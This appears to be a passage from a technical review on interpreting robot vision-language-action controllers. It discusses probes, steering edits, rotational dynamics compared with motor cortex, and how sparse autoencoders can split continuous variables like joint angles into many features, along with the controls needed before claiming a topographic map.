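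Probes predicted the hand's position with an R² of 0.81 to 1.00 and its orientation with an R² of 0.53 to 0.99. They predicted upcoming movements less accurately, especially in recordings from real robots. OpenVLA receives no joint readings, so its score must come from the image. The other controllers received readings of the robot's state where their design allowed it, and a near-perfect score for a controller with those readings may reflect little more than a copy of the input.

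In an earlier abstract, Buurmeijer and colleagues reported that action-related features were poorly separable in OpenVLA but easy to recover in π0.5. In the fuller version, they found these features in both designs, and the gap between simulated and real data was larger than any gap between designs. It therefore seems unwise to credit the action expert with making these features readable.

The team also steered with its probes. If a probe with weights w gives a reading r above some limit m, the smallest change to the activations that brings the reading down to the limit is

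u = (m − r) w / ‖w‖².

If w is (3, 4), the reading is 0.15 m and the limit is 0.10 m, then u is (−0.006, −0.008), which lowers the reading by 0.05 m to the limit. On a real arm, π0.5 picked up a mug of coffee by its handle in 74% of trials with such edits and 14% without them.

This need not conflict with the wrist edit that turned the arm the wrong way, because Buurmeijer and colleagues steered with probes for what the robot was going to do, such as how high it would lift an object or where it would grasp it. They do not report writing a false value for the hand's present position, which is the change most comparable to the wrist edit. However, the probes for upcoming movements that Ahmed and colleagues trained on π0.5 also pushed the arm in the wrong direction.

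In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) tested whether a controller's activations predict how the scene will change. They averaged the image-patch embeddings that enter the language model and trained probes to predict how this average would change. Across four sets of LIBERO tasks, the best probes had an R² of 0.09 to 0.18 one step ahead and 0.52 to 0.67 thirty steps ahead. The middle layers worked best, and probes on the activations did better than probes on the present embeddings alone.

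Molinari and colleagues take this as evidence of an internal world model. The repetitiveness of the LIBERO tasks could also explain it, because a network that represents the stage of a task already contains a lot of information about what the scene will look like two or three seconds later. The moving arm must account for some of the predicted change, but the averaged embeddings do not separate the arm from the objects, so the study is only indirect evidence about posture.

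### Rotating activity in a muscle-driven arm

MolmoBot computes each chunk of actions afresh from its current inputs. A recurrent network instead carries activity from one moment to the next, so its activations trace a path during every movement. That path makes recurrent networks easier to compare with motor cortex, where neuroscientists have often found that the combined activity of many neurons rotates during a reach.

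In *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) built a flexible arm with artificial muscles that contract when a current heats them. Through trial and error in simulation, a controller with 512 recurrent units learned to reach target points. It then controlled the real arm without further training, and the arm stopped within 5 mm of its targets on average.

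To look for rotation, the team used a method called jPCA. It fits the equation dx/dt = Mx, where x is the state of the network and M is a matrix that allows only rotation. In two dimensions,

M = [0, −ω; ω, 0],

and the change dx/dt is always at a right angle to x, so the state circles the origin at the rate ω. In the recurrent layer, the measured angle was consistently close to 90°. The fit was better than for artificial data with the same covariance, and networks without recurrent connections had weaker rotations.

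To find out what the rotation does, Chen and colleagues passed the strongest rotating component alone through the rest of the network and recorded how the arm would move. The movement was roughly perpendicular to the reach, and they propose that it corrects the arm's course. Cutting the output connections of the units that drive the rotation increased the reaching error more than cutting random connections did, which supports a role for the rotation in accurate control.

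Data from 141 neurons in a monkey's motor cortex showed similar sideways oscillations. This evidence is weaker because the team could not intervene in the monkey's brain and used a method that chooses the combination of neurons whose activity best matches the movement.

Activity before a reach and activity during it also lay in largely separate subspaces, with some overlap. *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* (Elsayed, 2016) describes a similar change between preparation and movement.

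However, rotation is not a very specific sign of cortex-like control. Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021, *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*) pushed monkeys' arms off position and found rotation in the somatosensory cortex as well as the motor cortex. In a commentary on that work, Sani and Shanechi (2021, *Sensory feedback can give rise to neural rotations*) discuss the possibility that the rotation relies on signals from the moving limb. Chen and colleagues argue that feedback delays do not cause the rotation in their controller, because it was the same in simulation and on the physical arm. But the controller received feedback in both settings, so the comparison does not rule out feedback itself as the cause.

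*Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* offers another explanation, in which waves of activity cross the cortex. When units become active one after another, their joint activity can rotate whether or not successive units are neighbours, but a wave on the cortex involves physical neighbours. The 512 units of the robot's controller have no positions, so their rotation cannot reveal such a wave. The rotation also describes how activity unfolds during a movement, not how it varies with posture.

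### The virtual rodent

Researchers were already using these methods on artificial controllers in 2019. In *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues trained a recurrent network to control 38 independent movements of a simulated rat. The network received joint angles, touch signals and images from a camera on the rat's head. It learned to make the rat jump over gaps, search a maze, climb out of a bowl and tap a ball twice with a set delay between taps.

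Merel and colleagues sorted moments of behaviour into 50 groups and checked whether groups with similar posture and movement also had similar network activity. Activity matched features of posture and behaviour better than it matched the forces at the joints. But the layers closest to the output did not strongly encode either the details of movement or the forces.

One of the team's figures shows the activity of the 128 units in each layer during the double tap, with a diagonal band running from the top unit to the bottom one. The band is not evidence of a topographic map, because the team had sorted the units by the time of their peak activity. The finding is that the units kept the same timing from one tap to the next.

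The team also overwrote the network's activity with a pattern recorded during another movement. Sometimes this made the rat spin, most reliably when they overwrote layers near the output, and the effect depended on the rat's posture at the time. This loosely resembles Graziano's experiments, in which stimulating the cortex of monkeys evoked whole actions, but Graziano stimulated one place on the cortex, while here the action depended on a pattern across a layer.

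A 2024 paper compared a later virtual rodent with recordings from real brains. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) report in *Author Correction* that an error in their code had dropped some recorded spikes and excluded usable neurons, and that they fixed it and repeated the analysis.

### How close is this to population coding in the cortex?

In a population code, many broadly tuned neurons together represent a quantity, and no single neuron is reliable. The controllers broadly resemble the cortex in this way. Position and wrist angle can be read from many units at once, they vary along a few dimensions, and different quantities can occupy separate subspaces.

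MolmoBot's backbone keeps the gripper's position and the target's position in separate subspaces, and monkey motor cortex separates the two arms in a similar way. *Independent representations of ipsilateral and contralateral limbs in primary motor cortex* reports that activity for the two arms lies in nearly orthogonal subspaces of the same population of neurons. A downstream area could therefore pick out the activity for one arm by weighting the neurons suitably, even if the neurons for both arms are mixed together.

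These similarities are not strong evidence of a shared mechanism, because the activations of almost any large network that responds smoothly to an angle will trace a smooth curve as the angle changes. The wrist's open arc probably depends a good deal on how engineers supply the joint reading. The cortex receives no such reading and has to estimate posture from signals in the muscles and skin.

Neuroscientists have also tested posture more directly than anyone has in a VLA. *Decoding hand kinematics from population responses in sensorimotor cortex during grasping* reconstructed the hand's joint angles from groups of 20 neurons and found them easier to recover than the joints' speeds. In *Tuning Curves for Arm Posture Control in Motor Cortex*, monkeys held a hand still at 27 points in space, with the forearm turned two ways at each point. Of 510 neurons, 411 responded differently across the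 54 postures. Their tuning was consistent with random connections, so widespread tuning to posture does not require an orderly layout, even in the cortex, where neurons have physical positions.

That design would suit a robot well. Turning the forearm while the hand stays at the same point changes only the posture, a comparison the MolmoBot experiments lack. Researchers could put a simulated Franka arm in a similar set of postures and record activations in the action expert and the image-only backbone.

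## Can sparse features hide a map or suggest one that is not there?

The activations for a joint's angles can lie along a curve, but each feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a single direction. An SAE may therefore split the curve into pieces and give each piece its own feature. A researcher who puts these pieces in order can then see a map that the controller does not have. The pieces can also be so uneven, and vary so much between training runs, that a smooth representation of the arm looks like unrelated features.

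Newer methods that give each feature several dimensions avoid part of the problem. Researchers recently applied them to robot controllers and found a feature ordered by the values of the robot's state readings. This feature is the closest yet to a posture feature, but it is not a map across units.

### Nine features for one wrist

The wrist joint that traced an open arc in MolmoBot turns through 345.6°, from −172.8° to +172.8°. Suppose the arc is part of a perfect circle, so that the activation at angle θ is (cos θ, sin θ), and the SAE lets only one feature be active at a time. A feature whose direction points at φ scores cos(θ − φ), so the active feature is the one closest to the current angle. If no feature may cover more than 40°, the arc needs at least nine features (345.6 / 40 = 8.64). If they are evenly spaced, they point at −153.6°, −115.2°, −76.8° and so on up to 153.6°, and each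 is active over 38.4°.

The SAE scores well on reconstruction, the usual measure, even though it splits one variable into nine features. Its error averages 3.7% of the activation's squared length over the arc and peaks at sin²(19.2°), or 11%, at the border between two features.

The nine features have arbitrary positions in the dictionary. The first three might be numbers 3071, 212 and 1458. If someone plots each feature's activity against the wrist angle and sorts the rows by preferred angle, a clean diagonal band appears. The band looks like a map, but its order comes from the sorting.

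Even the number of features depends on the SAE's settings. If the SAE allows two features to be active at once, four features with directions at 0°, 90°, 180° and −90° reconstruct the arc exactly, because their scores are the positive and negative parts of the cosine and sine. Each feature is active over roughly half a circle, and the one at 180° is active at both ends of the wrist's range. A researcher would report four broad features instead of nine narrow ones, even though the controller is the same.

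### The likeness to place cells

The nine narrow features resemble some neurons in animal brains. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus each fire when the animal is in one part of a room, and many neurons in the motor cortex fire most for one direction of movement. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) compare SAE features to cortical tuning curves and call the effect tiling. They trained five kinds of SAE on a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and plotted how features responded to different years. The responses were smooth, overlapped, and often covered only part of the range. Some features followed the year's last digit, so they became active every ten years. A feature that responded to a joint's angle in this repeating way would have several preferred angles, so its place in a row sorted by preferred angle would be arbitrary.

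The likeness is weak evidence about the controller, because the SAE's training objective is enough to produce it. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) explains that describing a point on a curve exactly takes as many active features as there are dimensions in the space the curve occupies. A single feature aimed at the right neighbourhood describes the point roughly. When the SAE can activate only a few features at once, the best solution is therefore to learn many features, one per neighbourhood. In the wrist example, the layer has only two units, a cosine and a sine, and neither prefers a narrow range of angles, so the narrow tuning exists only in the SAE.

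Place cells are also a poor model for a topographic map. Together they cover a room, but neighbouring cells in the hippocampus do not generally prefer neighbouring places. Even a perfect match with place cells would therefore be evidence only of ordered tuning, not of order across a surface.

### How a continuum comes to look scattered

SAEs trained on real networks seldom tile a curve this neatly. Bhalla and colleagues describe three patterns. In capture, one small, fixed group of features spans the space containing the curve and is active for every value. In shattering, the features divide the curve into nearly separate pieces, like the nine for the wrist. In dilution, many redundant features overlap and no small group accounts for the curve. On artificial data built from 48 known shapes, such as circles and helices, capture worked best with about four features active at a time. In Llama,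 the team had to combine far more features than a shape had dimensions before the reconstruction stopped improving, so these SAEs showed dilution. An SAE might well represent a joint angle in a robot controller the same way, with some features narrow, some broad and several nearly alike.

As a dictionary grows, one feature often splits into several narrower ones, which can further hide a variable such as wrist angle. The feature for one range of wrist angles might split into four, one each for reaching, grasping, carrying and placing. Nine ranges would then need 36 features, and someone naming them from videos would probably name them after the task rather than the wrist angle.

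Absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in language models in 2024, leaves gaps in a feature's tuning. Suppose one feature is active whenever the elbow is near 60°, and another is active when the robot lifts a mug, which it always does with the elbow near 60°. If the mug feature's direction also includes the elbow signal, that feature alone can represent both the lift and the elbow angle. The elbow feature is then inactive during every mug lift, and its tuning curve has a gap that isn't in the controller's own representation.

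Training runs also disagree. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained SAEs on vision models four times, changing nothing but the random seed, and compared the dictionaries with

stability(D, D′) = max over Π of (1/n) Tr(DᵀΠD′).

D and D′ each hold the n unit-length feature directions from one of two runs, and Π reorders one list (and can flip signs) to match the other as closely as possible. The score is the average cosine similarity of the matched pairs. For a TopK SAE on the vision model DINOv2, it was around 0.5. The team interprets this, to a first approximation, as half of the concepts surviving and half being replaced. The average would also be 0.5 if every direction had turned by 60°, so we can't tell from the score alone what changed.

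In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features recurred across random seeds. TopK SAEs, the type Grant and colleagues used in their robot work, depended more on the seed than an older design did. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for a robot controller.

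But a feature that fails to recur may still be part of something real. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. The average feature recurred in about 75% of runs, but a separate group recurred in almost none. Even so, the subspace that group spanned stayed much the same from run to run. The wrist example shows how this can happen, since turning all four broad features by 45° moves every preferred angle but keeps the reconstruction exact.

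This is only somewhat encouraging for anyone looking for a joint angle, because GPT-2's unstable features mostly responded to punctuation and word fragments, and removing them hardly changed the model's predictions. The study therefore gives little reason to think that unstable features are usually pieces of a continuous variable.

Researchers can try to regroup the pieces after training. Bhalla and colleagues record only whether each feature i is active (sᵢ = 1) or not (sᵢ = −1), and fit the probability of each pattern as

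p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

The term hᵢ accounts for how often a feature is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly two features tend to be active together or exclude each other. Features that each cover a different piece of the same curve are rarely active together, so their J is strongly negative. In a small test with nine features, three each for colours, days and temperatures, J separated the groups clearly, but the similarity of the features' directions did not. On a controller, the method might group the wrist features without using any joint readings.

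### Features with several dimensions

A more direct remedy is to let one feature hold the whole curve. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues do this with block-sparse featurizers, which come from the AI company Goodfire. The method divides the feature scores into blocks of b numbers and looks for the blocks that minimise

½‖x − Σ z_g D_g‖² + λ × (number of active blocks).

Here x is the activation, z_g holds the b numbers of block g, and the b rows of D_g are the directions they multiply. With b = 1 and scores of either sign, this reduces to an SAE. Finding the exact minimum is too slow in general, so the simplest version computes every block with one linear map, keeps the k blocks with the largest length ‖z_g‖, and sets the rest to zero.

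The penalty counts blocks regardless of how many numbers each one uses, so cutting a curve into pieces no longer lowers the penalty. One block with b = 2 can hold the entire wrist arc as z = (cos θ, sin θ). The length of z is 1 at every angle, which marks the wrist signal as present, and its direction gives the angle without any sorting. However, the axes inside a block have no meaning on their own, because rotating them and adjusting D_g to match gives the same reconstruction.

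In a test on artificial data made by summing known shapes, single blocks recovered 93% to 97% of each shape's variance, compared with about 53% for an SAE. The test favoured blocks because the data had the structure that the method assumes.

The results on InceptionV1, an older image classifier, are more convincing, and they involve a variable much like a joint angle. Neurons in its early layers each detect curved lines at a narrow range of orientations. SAE features filled in gaps between those neurons but were just as narrow. A single block stayed active at every orientation as the team rotated a curve through 360°. The block's path was more complex than a circle, with 59% of its variance repeating once per turn, 18% twice and 12% three times. When the team fed the same block a plain circle plus random noise, the two faster components fell to about 0.04% each, so they came from the network.

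In DINOv3, a newer vision model, each block could use up to 16 dimensions, but blocks used about three on average. One block's strength followed the brightness of the light as a simulated sun moved around twelve objects.

One demonstration produced a grid that looks much like a topographic map, although the units of the image generator it used have no such layout. After the generator was trained, the team fitted a self-organising map to the activations of its block for hats and generated a picture at each point of the grid, where neighbouring hats look alike.

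### Blocks in robot controllers

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun suggested that robot models might need their own variant of the featurizer, because these models' activations follow a path through time. The first test, *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), largely kept the existing design. The team trained three-dimensional blocks on the backbones of MolmoAct2, π0.5 and MolmoBot. They kept every token separate and used about 50 million activations per layer, far more than earlier SAE studies of VLAs. They also trained SAEs on the same data, with the same total number of active coordinates.

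In many blocks, each SAE feature covered only part of a shape that the block represented as a whole. For example, one gripper block formed an X, and a separate SAE feature covered each side of the gripper. This is direct evidence that SAEs also split continuous variables in robot controllers.

The most relevant block comes from layer 13 of MolmoAct2, a controller that receives its state readings as special tokens, each with a value from 0 to 255. The block's activations formed three looping branches that merged into a shared stretch. Values were in order along the curves, and the layout also depended on which reading a token held. If the special tokens began as unrelated random vectors, as new tokens usually do, training must have created this order. But each token carries only one number, and the block does not represent the posture of the whole arm. It may order numbers in general, as Llama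 does with years.

Another block, in layer 7, responded to image patches showing the robot, and different regions of the block responded to different parts of the arm. This is a little like somatotopy in activation space. The match would be closer if adjacent parts of the arm were represented in adjacent regions of the block, and if this held when the camera moved. In π0.5, a block followed the gripper's x, y and z position, but the example covers a single episode, in which position, joint angles and time all change together.

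Individual blocks predicted the robot's state and progress better than individual SAE features, but the probe gets three numbers from a block and only one from an SAE feature. When the team steered MolmoAct2 towards a different object by editing the noun in the instruction, the robot finished the task in 93.3% of trials with blocks and 75.0% with SAE features. But when the team edited image patches, the SAE features carried over better to new situations. The team did not steer with the block for state readings, so it is unknown whether the controller uses that block. The team also left out the action experts, which receive the joint readings in MolmoBot.

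### Controls for a claim of topography

Suppose someone reports a row of SAE features that follow the elbow from straight to bent. An obvious first check is to retrain the SAE with several seeds, but matching feature directions by cosine similarity is not enough. If a second run shifted all nine wrist features by half their width, every preferred angle would change, yet each feature would still match its nearest partner with a cosine of 0.94. The features from each run should cover the same range of joint angles and span the same subspace, even if the individual features differ.

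An untrained copy of the controller shows how much of the order exists before learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Automatic explanations of the features often scored about as well as those for trained models, especially in larger models, though the features were simpler and tended to respond to single words. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that SAEs on a trained model did clearly better on most tests that use known labels, so a specific enough test can distinguish trained models from random ones. Comparing against an untrained copy matters most for an action expert that receives joint readings. Random weights would pass those readings on in some form, so an SAE could find features tuned to the elbow in a network that has never controlled an arm.

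A further control is to train an SAE on the raw joint angles, without the controller. If it produces a similar row of features, the row reflects the SAE and the postures in the data. No study seems to have run this control. If there are seven joints and the SAE can use seven active features at a time, 14 features (one for each direction of each joint) reconstruct the angles perfectly, and no tiling appears. A fair version would allow fewer active features, or first use a fixed random network to expand the angles to the width of the controller's layer.

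Shuffled labels show how many tuned features to expect by chance. In a dictionary of 8,192 features, a test with a 1% error rate would pick out about 82 even if none were related to the elbow. Because successive video frames are nearly identical, swapping the joint recordings of whole episodes is safer than shuffling single frames. Similarity scores can also be above zero by chance. When *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* compared controllers using shuffled variables, the scores were 0.11 to 0.18 for the wrist and the gripper's position.

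The preferred angles should also hold for postures and scenes that were not used to find them. A harder test would be to leave a range of angles out of the SAE's training data. If part of the wrist arc were missing, a two-dimensional block would still reconstruct the missing angles, because the rest of the arc defines the same plane, but an SAE that tiles the arc would have no feature for them.

A feature that seems to encode posture may instead track the phase of the task, as the feature for the arm's starting pose might, and this is the hardest possibility to rule out. The MolmoBot team faced a similar problem with a probe that detected contact between the gripper and the target with 91.3% accuracy in ordinary runs, because contact always comes at about the same point in a task. The team therefore moved the object into the gripper too early, or out of it during a grasp, and the same probe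 still did well above chance. For the elbow, researchers could put the arm in the same set of postures while it is reaching, carrying and placing. A feature that encodes an elbow angle of 60° should be active at that angle in all three phases and inactive at other angles.
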